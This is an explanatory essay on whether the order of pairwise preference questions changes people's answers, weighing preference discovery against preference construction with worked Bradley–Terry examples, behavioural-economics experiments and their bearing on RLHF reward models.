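# Whether the order of pairwise questions changes the preferences people express

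## Pairwise questions and the two explanations of the answers

A pairwise question asks a person which of two options they prefer. From the answers to enough such questions, a researcher or a computer system can work out how that person ranks a long list of options. An invented example shows why the order of the questions might matter. A woman is choosing between flat A, which is close to her work, flat B, which is large, and flat C, which is cheap. On Monday a letting agent asks her to compare A with B, then A with C, then B with C. She picks A, A and C, so her favourite is A, which won both of its comparisons. A week later another agent asks her to compare B with C, then A with C, then A with B. This time she picks C, C and A, so her favourite is now C, although only her answer about A and C has changed.

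She may have liked A slightly better all along and given the wrong answer the second time because she liked the two flats almost equally and was in a hurry. This explanation fits preference discovery, the view that people have stable preferences but report them with error, often becoming more accurate with practice.

She may instead have made no mistake on either day. Choosing A over B on Monday may have got her thinking about the journey to work, which was still on her mind when the agent brought up C. A week later, she first chose a cheap flat over a large one, and may have still been thinking about rent when she answered the next question. Preference construction is the view that people form preferences, at least in part, while answering. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods for learning preferences typically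 assume that preferences are stable, while psychological research indicates that people often construct them during the questioning.

Noise is variation between answers to the same question while the underlying preference stays the same. Drift is a change in the underlying preference, whatever its cause. If the woman's rent went up during the week and she began to care more about money, that would be drift, even though the questions didn't cause it. Order-induced drift is drift caused by the sequence of questions. One woman's two sessions can't establish it, partly because she had already been through the first session when she began the second. That would require randomly assigning many people to one order or the other and finding that the two groups' preferences then differ.

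### Why ask about two things at a time

Pairwise questions are an alternative to asking for scores, which are hard to compare because people use the scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that when experts scored aesthetic quality, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. When the experts compared pairs instead, their rankings were somewhat closer to the group's. The correlation between an expert's ranking and the consensus, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. This doesn't show whether the experts had these preferences before they were asked, since people can agree on a preference that they all formed on the spot.

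People also make comparisons quickly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and the average answer took three to five seconds. They found comparisons easier for people to provide than numerical scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people preferred.

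Each answer to a pairwise question gives only a little information, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Three flats make three pairs, but 20 make 190 and 100 make 4,950. Designers therefore ask long series of questions, or use adaptive questioning, in which the answers so far determine the next question. Either way, people answer most of the questions after they have already answered many others.

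### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from a pile of answers to a ranking, most systems use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option i a hidden value u_i and turns the difference between two values into a probability:

P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

Suppose the woman's values are 1.0 for flat A, 0.6 for C and 0 for B. The gap between A and C is 0.4, so she will pick A over C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60% of the time. Her error rate on this pair, the probability that her answer contradicts her underlying preference, is therefore about 40%. Two independent answers to the question would disagree about 48% of the time, so her change of favourite would not be surprising.

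Each probability depends only on the difference between two values, so adding 5 to all three values leaves every probability unchanged. A woman who loves all three flats can therefore have the same probabilities as one who can barely stand them. Christiano and colleagues compare the hidden values to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

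Kaufmann and colleagues explain where the Bradley–Terry formula comes from. Each option has a fixed value, but the person perceives that value with a random disturbance added and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. If they follow the normal distribution, the result is an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Under this account, errors almost disappear when the gap in value is large, but real people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the probability of a correct answer at 95%.

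The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the values u stay fixed throughout the questioning and that the error in one answer is independent of the error in the next. The probability of a whole session is therefore the product of the probabilities of its answers. For the woman's Monday answers, that is 0.73 × 0.60 × 0.65, or about 28%. For her answers a week later, it is 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 19%. Because the order of multiplication does not affect a product, an analyst could shuffle the answers, fit the model again and get the same values. The order of the questions carries no information under the model, but this is a consequence of its assumptions rather than a finding about people.

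Her values might instead change as she answers, with a flat's value rising by 0.5 each time she picks it. If she has just picked A over B, the gap between A and C grows from 0.4 to 0.9 and she picks A over C 71% of the time. If she has just picked C over B, the gap shrinks to −0.1 and she picks A 48% of the time. This is a large order-induced drift. Yet an analyst who pooled equal numbers of answers from the two situations would see her pick A about 59% of the time, almost exactly what fixed values with a gap of 0.4 predict. The model would seem to fit well, and the analyst would attribute the remaining variation to noise.

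Textbooks acknowledge that the model is a simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs and the absence of cycles among the model's assumptions, and adds that they are often violated in practice. But a violation is not necessarily evidence for construction. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute dominates each comparison. Someone could hold these cyclic preferences for years and give the same three answers in any order, so there would be no drift even though no single set of values would fit her answers.

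### Sequence order and position order

The word "order" has two meanings in this literature. Sequence order is the order in which a person gets the pairwise questions, such as whether A against B comes before or after A against C. Position order is which of the two options comes first, or on the left, within one question. If the letting agent puts the photograph of flat A on the left of the screen and then swaps the photographs, he changes the position order but not the sequence order.

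Position order is fairly easy to deal with. Suppose the woman leans a little to the left-hand photograph, as though it were worth an extra 0.3. She then picks A over C 67% of the time when A is on the left and 52% when it is on the right. The average is about 60%, which is how often she would pick A without the lean. Researchers can show each pair both ways round, or decide the sides at random, as the annotation procedure in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) does. Neither remedy addresses sequence order, because each person can answer only one question first.

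Much published work on "order effects" concerns only the position of the options within a question, and often studies language models instead of people. *The Order Effect* (2025) includes a test in which language models compare two answers to a question, then compare them again with the answers swapped. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has an appendix titled "Order Effects" about language models that keep replying "A" whichever option carries that letter. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did test people, showing them 15 pairs of texts and then the same pairs reversed, but its term "order bias" also refers to position. Such results provide little evidence about whether an earlier question changes the answer to a later one.

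*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes a survey on which COVID-19 patients should have priority. One group answered questions picked by an algorithm, then did three short puzzles meant to clear their memory, then answered questions picked at random. A second group did the same in reverse order, so that neither set of questions always came first. The researchers also randomised how they presented the two alternatives in the final comparison.

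Even a real order effect need not mean that preferences have drifted. Kaufmann and colleagues list changing preferences as one reason the order of questions can affect the answers, along with growing familiarity with the task and changes in effort due to tiredness or boredom. A tired person makes more errors on the pairs that come late in a session, even if her preferences stay the same.

### What RLHF does with the answers

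Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts which output people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a Bradley–Terry model, except that a neural network computes the value u from the request and the response, so it can score outputs nobody has compared. Christiano and colleagues used the same idea in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, using between half an hour and five hours of human time per task. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.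 According to Lambert, it is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks with checkable results.

The reward model's estimate depends on which explanation of the answers is right. If people's values are fixed, the estimate of A's 60% share against C will typically be off by about five percentage points with 100 independent answers, and by about half a point with 10,000. If values instead move as in the example above, and every annotator has just picked A over B, the estimate will settle on 71%, and more answers collected in the same way will only make that figure more precise. If they had all just picked C over B, it would have settled on 48%. Another model would then be trained on whichever figure the order of questions produced.

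Standard practice assumes that each person has a preference about a response, that the task captures it, and that combining many people's answers recovers the true signal. Researchers have long debated how to combine the answers, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should first check whether the answers are preferences at all. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about unfamiliar or value-laden judgments. They think stable preferences are plausible where one response is clearly better, and they accept that a choice made in 75% of contexts can be a weak preference worth training on. Defenders of current practice can reply that a richer model of noise, with separate parameters for each annotator, would absorb the irregularities. Ghafouri and colleagues counter that an answer with no preference behind it and an answer that depends on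 context need different treatment, which extra noise parameters do not provide.

If the order in which pairs appear affects the answers, it could affect many of them. The contractors in the 2017 experiments compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for a single task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record of a comparison as the prompt, the response the annotator preferred and the response the annotator rejected. This record omits what the annotator saw just before. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items and timing information needed to check whether the answers are stable.

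## The case that people discover preferences they already have

The idea that fixed preferences can produce changing answers is older than the Bradley–Terry model. L. L. Thurstone published his version, the law of comparative judgment, in 1927. It covers judgments such as which of two weights is heavier, and he soon applied it to opinions, such as which of two crimes is more serious. As in the Bradley–Terry model, a person's impressions of an option vary at random around a fixed value u, but here they follow the normal distribution, with a width σ that can differ from one option to another. If her impressions of the two options are independent, then

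P(i chosen over j) = Φ((u_i − u_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

where Φ turns a distance along the standard bell curve into a probability. Take the woman choosing a flat, who values A at 1.0 and C at 0.6. If σ is 1 for both flats, she picks A over C 61% of the time. If she gets better at judging flats and σ falls to 0.25, she picks A 87% of the time. Preference discovery, in Thurstone's terms, is a fall in σ while u stays where it is.

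Economists later developed the same idea into random utility theory. Many of them attribute the random part of a person's impression to whatever the researcher can't see, such as the person's mood, and not necessarily to a mistake. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) point out in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* that many prominent theories of this kind share the Bradley–Terry assumption that choices depend only on each option's value. In these theories, an earlier question can matter only if it changes one of those values.

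### Plott's hypothesis

Thurstone's law allows σ to fall but doesn't explain why it would. The economist Charles Plott proposed an explanation, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He claimed that people "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice" (quoted in Tufano, 2008, *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*).

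Plott describes three stages in how people's choices develop. In the first, people new to a task choose impulsively and partly at random. In the second, after repetition and with something at stake, their choices come to reflect stable preferences. In the third, they also take into account that other people are choosing rationally. This last stage matters in a market but hardly at all when someone is saying which flat she likes.

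*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker in which people repeatedly chose between gambles. Their choices moved closer to standard theory when they got feedback, but not when they got none. A long series of pairwise questions usually comes without feedback, so Plott's hypothesis doesn't imply that answering 200 of them is enough for people to discover their preferences. The paper also cites Braga and Starmer's distinction between learning how a task works and learning what one likes. Someone whose answers settle after 20 questions may only have learned how the task works.

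In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but defends keeping it because no alternative accomplishes as much. In a 1996 reply, recounted in Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained that Plott treated good choices as needing no explanation and used psychology to explain only the bad ones. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explained only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, so the illusion helps to explain how they judge distance in general. This is a good objection to Plott's way of explaining choices, but people could still have stable preferences.

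The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defended a more modest version in 2008. He accepted that how a question is asked influences many choices, but argued that people also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like certain things before encountering them. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why people like some new products and not others. On this account, a woman who has never tasted lemon ice cream may already have a preference about it, in the sense that her palate determines how much she will enjoy it, even though she couldn't report that preference.

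### Why inconsistent answers do not refute it

Random reversals are consistent with this view, since Thurstone's law predicts them whenever two options are close. Systematic inconsistency, which looks more damaging, also occurs in tasks that clearly have a right answer. Mezzadri and Woodford showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one number from each sequence at a time, and rewarded them for telling which sequence had the higher average. They then changed which numbers appeared together, while keeping the numbers in each sequence the same. People were most accurate when the paired numbers were close in size, so the presentation influenced their choices even though the correct answer was already fixed. A similar effect in a question about flats could come from the way people process information, and wouldn't show that they had no preference beforehand.

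Economists usually expect preferences to obey expected utility theory, which is a harder test for the hypothesis. The theory ranks gambles by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both chances in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so the theory requires anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in one pair to prefer it in the other. A defender of discovered preferences can reply that these people lacked experience or had too little at stake.

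Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, worked out what could distort an experiment if the hypothesis were true, and recommended that each person face just one distinct choice with real consequences. This design also largely rules out effects from the order of questions, because no other real choice comes first. They reviewed tests that had used it and found the same violations of expected utility theory as in other studies. Sugden adds that he and his colleagues often saw violations persist after repeated, paid experience, sometimes in a market.

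These results count against the claim that people's discovered preferences are rational in the economists' sense, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that those preferences are stable. A woman who always takes the sure $3,000 and always takes the 20% chance of $4,000 violates expected utility theory, but her preferences are stable, and the order of the questions need not affect them.

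Other results favour discovery. In *Preference learning versus coherent arbitrariness*, Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2006) found that repetition brought people's stated valuations closer to what standard theory predicts. They took this as evidence against the view that people build consistent answers around an arbitrary starting point. In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel call the overall evidence mixed.

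### Dutta's model of unfinished comparisons

In *Gradual pairwise comparison and stochastic choice*, Dutta (2020) describes a person who has fully rational preferences but doesn't always finish comparing her options. She compares them two at a time, starting with the easiest comparison, and eliminates the losers. She may stop early because she is tired or short of time, and she then chooses among the remaining options with equal odds.

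Dutta's example has three lotteries. Lottery a pays $7,100 with probability 3/4 and otherwise $1,005. Lottery b pays $7,000 or $1,000 with the same probabilities. Lottery c pays $6,650 with probability 4/5 and otherwise $490. The woman prefers a to b and b to c. She always sees that a beats b, since it pays more either way. When she chooses between c and one other lottery, she completes the comparison a third of the time and otherwise picks at random. Her chance of picking a over c is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or 2/3. When offered all three, she eliminates b and has less energy left to compare a with c, so she completes that comparison only a fifth of the time.

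| Lotteries on offer | Picks a | Picks b | Picks c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 100% | 0% | – |
| a and c | 67% | – | 33% |
| b and c | – | 67% | 33% |
| a, b and c | 60% | 0% | 40% |

In Dutta's model, a person with fixed preferences can pick option c 33% of the time when the only alternative is b, but 40% of the time when a is also available. Random utility theory rules this out, because it implies that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. A researcher might therefore mistakenly conclude that her preferences change with the options on offer. Dutta proves that her choices still reveal her preferences. She prefers one option to another exactly when there is some set containing both from which she picks the first more often than any other option.

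With only two options, the model's predictions depend only on s, the probability that she stops before comparing them. When she stops early, she guesses, and half her guesses are wrong, so her error rate is e = s/2. If tiredness late in a session raises s from 0.2 to 0.6, her error rate rises from 10% to 30%. It can approach 50% but never reach it, because Dutta assumes that she always has some chance of finishing. Fatigue can therefore cause more errors, but it can't make her usually choose the option she likes less. The model could not explain it if the same woman usually picked A over C after one series of questions and C over A after another.

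In Dutta's model, the woman makes her comparisons within a single choice and in her own order, not in a sequence set by a researcher. But another of Dutta's examples suggests how such a sequence could help or hinder her. She is choosing between bundles of three goods, a = (4, 10, 4), b = (3, 13, 4) and c = (5, 13, 2), and she again prefers a to b and b to c. Comparing a with c is hard because they differ in all three goods, and she picks a only 67% of the time. Bundle b differs from each of the others in just two goods. When b is also on offer, she first sees that b beats c and then often sees that a beats b, so she never picks c and picks a 83% of the time. Someone who had just answered the two easy questions might get the hard one right for the same reason, if she remembered her answers, but she wouldn't have that help if the hard question came first.

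### What the view predicts about order

Preference discovery is therefore compatible with order effects. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to two groups and asks both the same questions in different orders. The groups' early answers may differ, and one group may learn faster. After enough questions, however, the same share of each group should choose A over C, apart from chance differences.

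Suppose everyone in both groups prefers A but starts with an error rate of 40%. The error rate halves every 10 questions in the group that begins with easy questions, and every 20 in the other group. After 20 questions, 90% of the first group and 80% of the second choose A, a difference that a large experiment would easily detect. After 100 questions, the shares are 99.96% and 98.75%. The order affected how quickly errors fell, but everyone preferred A throughout.

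Tufano makes a similar prediction for repeated auctions with randomly assigned participants. Inexperienced sellers may all ask too much, so the average asking price can change as they learn, but it should change in the same way in every market. His results went against this and favoured the shaping hypothesis, under which people adjust their valuations towards the prices they have seen.

Kahneman described an order effect of the kind this view permits in an email to Sugden in 2015. He had informally asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they already had, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who got the lost-ticket question first often said no, then switched to yes when they got the cash question. People who got the cash question first said yes and stuck with it. Both groups ended at yes, which Kahneman thought people felt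 better reflected their true selves. He gave no numbers, so the example illustrates the prediction but does little to support it. He also described a case in which people seemed to have no existing preference to discover. When they saw that they had chosen differently between the same two public health programmes, depending on whether the question mentioned lives saved or lives lost, they were dumbfounded and could not say which answer was theirs.

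The prediction is weak because "enough" practice is undefined. If two groups still differ after 200 questions, a defender can say that the groups needed 400 questions, better incentives, or feedback. The hypothesis is testable only if its defenders specify in advance how much practice should be enough.

### The hot stove effect

Order can also permanently affect people whose tastes never change. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. After one bad experience, the cat avoids all stove lids, so it never learns that the cold ones are safe.

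Suppose a woman gets a spoonful of whichever ice cream she picks. She knows that vanilla is worth 6 to her. Lemon is worth 8, but she has never had it, and she always tries a new flavour once. Straight after something very sweet, lemon tastes sour and seems worth only 5. On the first day, a researcher asks her to choose between lemon and vanilla and between toffee and coffee. She picks toffee over coffee. On every later day, he asks only about lemon and vanilla.

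If the lemon question comes first, she finds that lemon is worth 8 and picks it from then on. If the toffee question comes first, lemon seems worth 5, so she goes back to vanilla and never finds out that she was wrong. More questions wouldn't help, because she would answer vanilla every time. If the toffee had instead made a poor flavour taste good, she would have picked that flavour again and noticed the mistake.

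If each group contained many people like her, random assignment to different orders would produce a lasting difference between the groups' answers, and a researcher who looked only at those answers would report order-induced drift. But everyone's tastes would have stayed the same, and only their beliefs about lemon would differ. The difference would disappear if everyone tasted a fresh spoonful of both flavours, with nothing sweet beforehand.

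Delaney and colleagues showed that people stop sampling too early. They had 646 people spend a budget on imaginary fruits, and the researchers had assigned each fruit a fixed number of points. Buyers saw only a rough guess of a fruit's worth until they bought one. They could always buy bread, which they knew was worth 65 points. Among those who played 20 rounds, 86% tried no new fruit in the last three, but only half had tried every fruit. About a third had tried every fruit that looked better than bread and still missed at least one that was better. By then the guesses for untried fruits were about 15 points too low on average, because people had tried the overrated fruits and corrected those guesses.

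The researchers didn't compare different sequences, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often question order triggers it. In a later paper, *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) conclude that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at a person's true preferences. Consistent answers at the end of a long session therefore don't prove that someone has discovered what they like.

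The effect depends on people learning only about the option they choose. It is a serious possibility with food, films or holidays, but much less likely with an annotator who reads two complete answers before picking the better one, because she learns about both.

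## The case that people build preferences while answering

For some questions, a person may have no preference until someone asks for one. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) argued that people facing complex or unfamiliar decisions, such as which job to take or which surgery to have, construct their answer on the spot rather than reading it off a "master list." He opens with a joke about three baseball umpires and sides with the one who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," over the two who call them as they see them or as they are.

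Slovic drew on work by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who described an "adaptive decision maker" who changes her method to suit the task. With two flats to compare, she may weigh all their features. With 30 flats and ten minutes, she may drop every flat above a certain rent. She may also ignore whatever two flats have in common, or go by the feature that matters most to her. Different methods can lead her to choose different flats from the same list. Someone who believes that people discover their preferences can call all but one of those choices mistakes, but a supporter of construction denies that there has to be a correct one, because the person choosing may never have decided how much extra rent a shorter journey is worth.

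Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions in *Value Elicitation* (1991). At one end, people have fully formed values for anything they might be asked about, and the researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other end, they have a few basic values and must work out what those imply each time a new question comes up. In between, they have stable values that only partly determine their answer.

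Few authors argue that preferences are always constructed or always inherent. Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's defense of inherent preferences, agrees with him that research on construction may have gone too far. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, find a consensus in the work they review that people do not always have stable, consistent preferences but construct them when necessary.

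### Preference reversals

Much of the early evidence comes from gambles. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The researchers expected people to choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Someone setting a price has an obvious starting point, the amount she could win, and tends not to lower it enough to allow for the odds. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and pays more attention to the odds.

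In the first experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 73% of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 83% never showed it. Students felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others, so they were not just indifferent.

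Lichtenstein and Slovic then checked whether noise alone could explain the results. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer the safer bet, and that everyone makes random errors, at rate r when choosing and rate s when pricing. The chances of the two kinds of mismatch are then

P(choose safer bet, price long shot higher) = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

P(choose long shot, price safer bet higher) = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

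To fit all the answers, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when p is one half, and the two kinds of mismatch should then be equally common, but the first made up 42.5% of the answers and the second 3.1%. This rules out random errors of the kind in the model, but not a consistent tendency to overprice long shots.

In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six reversed whenever they had chosen the safer bet, and another five sometimes did. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed afterwards had chosen the safer bet and priced it at 400 points all three times, but had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

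The interviewer showed some students how she could exploit such answers. She could sell them the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the safer bet they preferred, buy that back at their lower price, and start again. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after this demonstration. The other two refused, insisting their original answers reflected their true feelings.

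In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same pattern among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, tried to eliminate the reversals. In 1979 he and David Grether listed 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters had been psychologists, and designed experiments to address them. To their surprise, people kept reversing their preferences. According to Slovic, researchers finally eliminated the effect in the 1990s, in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and were heavily penalized for inconsistency. Plott's hypothesis predicts this, but people could also learn to avoid a penalty for inconsistency without discovering which bet they prefer.

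Preference reversals are a bigger problem for anyone who expects prices and choices to agree than for someone who asks only pairwise questions. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) looked at how people who had reversed chose between each bet and a fixed sum of money that lay between the prices they had given the two bets. In 90% of the reversals, the choices fitted a single ranking and only the prices were inconsistent with it. People reversed mainly because they overpriced the long shot. Slovic warns that "overpriced" only describes how the prices differ from the choices, and doesn't mean that the choices are a person's true preference.

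Pairwise questions may have a bias of their own, because they tend to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People making a choice look for a reason, and saving more lives is a good one, whereas people filling in a number consider how much money a life saved is worth.

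Preferences can also reverse outside gambling and road safety. When Slovic and his colleagues asked about cleaner air and a better computer, 41% of people chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, concluded that people who design environmental surveys should act as architects, helping people build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists looking for one that already exists.

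### Query theory

Reversals show that the method of asking matters, and query theory may explain how one question could affect the next. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed the theory in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). They suggest that people value something by silently asking themselves a series of questions and answering from memory. Someone selling a mug first asks herself why she should keep it, then why she should take the money. Recalling one set of reasons makes the other harder to recall, an effect psychologists call output interference. Fewer reasons for taking the money therefore come to mind, and she sets a high price.

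Johnson and his colleagues tested this with an experiment in which some people receive a mug they can sell, while others choose between the mug and various sums of money. The sellers typically demand at least twice as much as the choosers do. Economists usually explain this gap by saying that people dislike losing a thing more than they like gaining it. The researchers asked people to list their thoughts as they decided, and found that sellers and choosers recalled different reasons and that these reasons predicted the values they gave. They then controlled the order in which people considered the two sets of reasons. Reversing the usual order could eliminate the gap between sellers and choosers, and changing the order could produce a similar gap among people who didn't own the mug.

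This is good evidence that order can affect a valuation, since the experimenters themselves set the order of people's thoughts within a single valuation. Applying the theory to a series of pairwise questions also requires assuming that an earlier question influences which reasons a person recalls first in a later one. For example, if the woman looking for a flat is still thinking about the journey to work when the agent brings up C, she may find it harder to remember how little money she had left last month.

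Query theory depends on people recalling their reasons from memory. It makes no direct prediction about someone who has all the relevant information in front of her, although what she notices first might still influence what she notices next. An annotator has little to recall when she compares two short answers about arithmetic, but she may have to draw on a lot of her own experience to decide which of two replies to a grieving person is kinder.

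### Constraint satisfaction

People may also adjust how much they care about each attribute until one option is clearly ahead. Suppose the woman starts to lean towards flat A. A short journey then begins to seem more important and low rent less so, which makes her lean further towards A. Psychologists have modelled this with networks in which beliefs that fit together strengthen each other and weaken those that conflict with them. The network settles when the beliefs are consistent, a process called constraint satisfaction.

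In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students to imagine looking for a job. The students first rated how desirable various features would be, such as a private office or a long commute, and how important each kind of feature was. After an unrelated task, they chose between offers from two companies. Splendor offered an 18-minute commute and a private office, but low pay and little holiday. Bonnie's Best offered better pay and more holiday, but a 40-minute commute and a cubicle. The researchers put one company in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and varied which company got which location.

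Location had a large effect. When Splendor was in the lively area, 92% of students chose it, and when it was in the dull area, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. When the students rated the features again, they gave higher ratings than before to those of the job they had chosen and lower ratings to those of the job they had rejected, even though the researchers left location out of this comparison. A pleasant neighbourhood is a sensible reason to take a job, but it doesn't justify a change in how much someone values other features, such as holidays.

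People might have been justifying a decision they had already made. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the difference in location. They told 80 other students to wait before deciding, because a corporation might buy one of the companies and cancel its new jobs. The students rated the features again while they waited, and only afterwards said which job they were leaning towards. They then heard that there would be no takeover and made their choice. The researchers combined the ratings into a score that is positive when the ratings favour Splendor and negative when they favour Bonnie's Best.

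| Final choice | Before seeing the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's Best | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Splendor | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Students who chose Bonnie's Best had made most of their shift before they committed to a choice. Those who chose Splendor shifted little, and their changes in this score were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore only partly supports the claim that the shift comes before the decision. Related research has found that people interpret new information in favour of whichever option is leading.

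Noise could also account for some of the shift. A student who hates commuting might have understated this in her first ratings, then chosen Splendor for its short commute and rated commuting more accurately afterwards. Her rating would have moved towards her choice without any change in what she wanted. This is less of a concern in the first experiment, where the location the researchers assigned strongly influenced the choice. The concern is greater in the second, where the two groups already differed before they saw the offers.

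Simon and colleagues say that the shifts were smaller than those they had found with legal arguments, and that they found no preference reversals. Nobody came to prefer a lower salary to a higher one. A shift in the ratings can still matter if it carries over to the next choice, and earlier work on legal decisions had found that this happened when two decisions involved similar issues. The shift would matter less if it faded quickly, a possibility that Simon et al. (2008) later examined.

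### Coherent arbitrariness

People could also give consistent answers that all depend on an accidental starting point. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called this *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number and say whether they would pay that many dollars for each of six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet both groups valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and a rare wine more than an ordinary one.

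In another experiment, the researchers played students an unpleasant sound and asked whether they would listen to it again for a suggested payment. Students who first considered 50 cents later demanded about 60 cents, and those who first considered 10 cents demanded about 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds. The first number influenced the level of all their answers, but not how the answers related to each other.

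Another experiment bears more directly on question order. Students heard three different sounds, with suggested payments that either rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents or fell from 90 to 50 to 10. Both groups considered 50 cents for the second sound, but those who had started at 90 cents demanded more for it. An earlier question thus affected a later answer, although the questions were about prices rather than which of two sounds was worse.

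Other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects this large. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) used a similar procedure and found very weak effects with common consumer goods and none with lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

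Maniadis and his colleagues also explained why a striking first result may be wrong. Suppose one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. Researchers who tested 1,000 such hypotheses would correctly confirm 80 and wrongly confirm 45, so more than a third of their positive results would be false. A few independent replications would make it much clearer which results to believe.

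In a 2021 meta-analysis, Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides still found a moderate average effect across 53 studies of how an initial number affects what people will pay or accept. It seems reasonable to believe that a first number can influence a valuation, but not that it usually does so as much as the keyboard experiment suggests. Bateman and colleagues also found that repetition brings valuations closer to standard theory, which is a reason to doubt that the influence is permanent.

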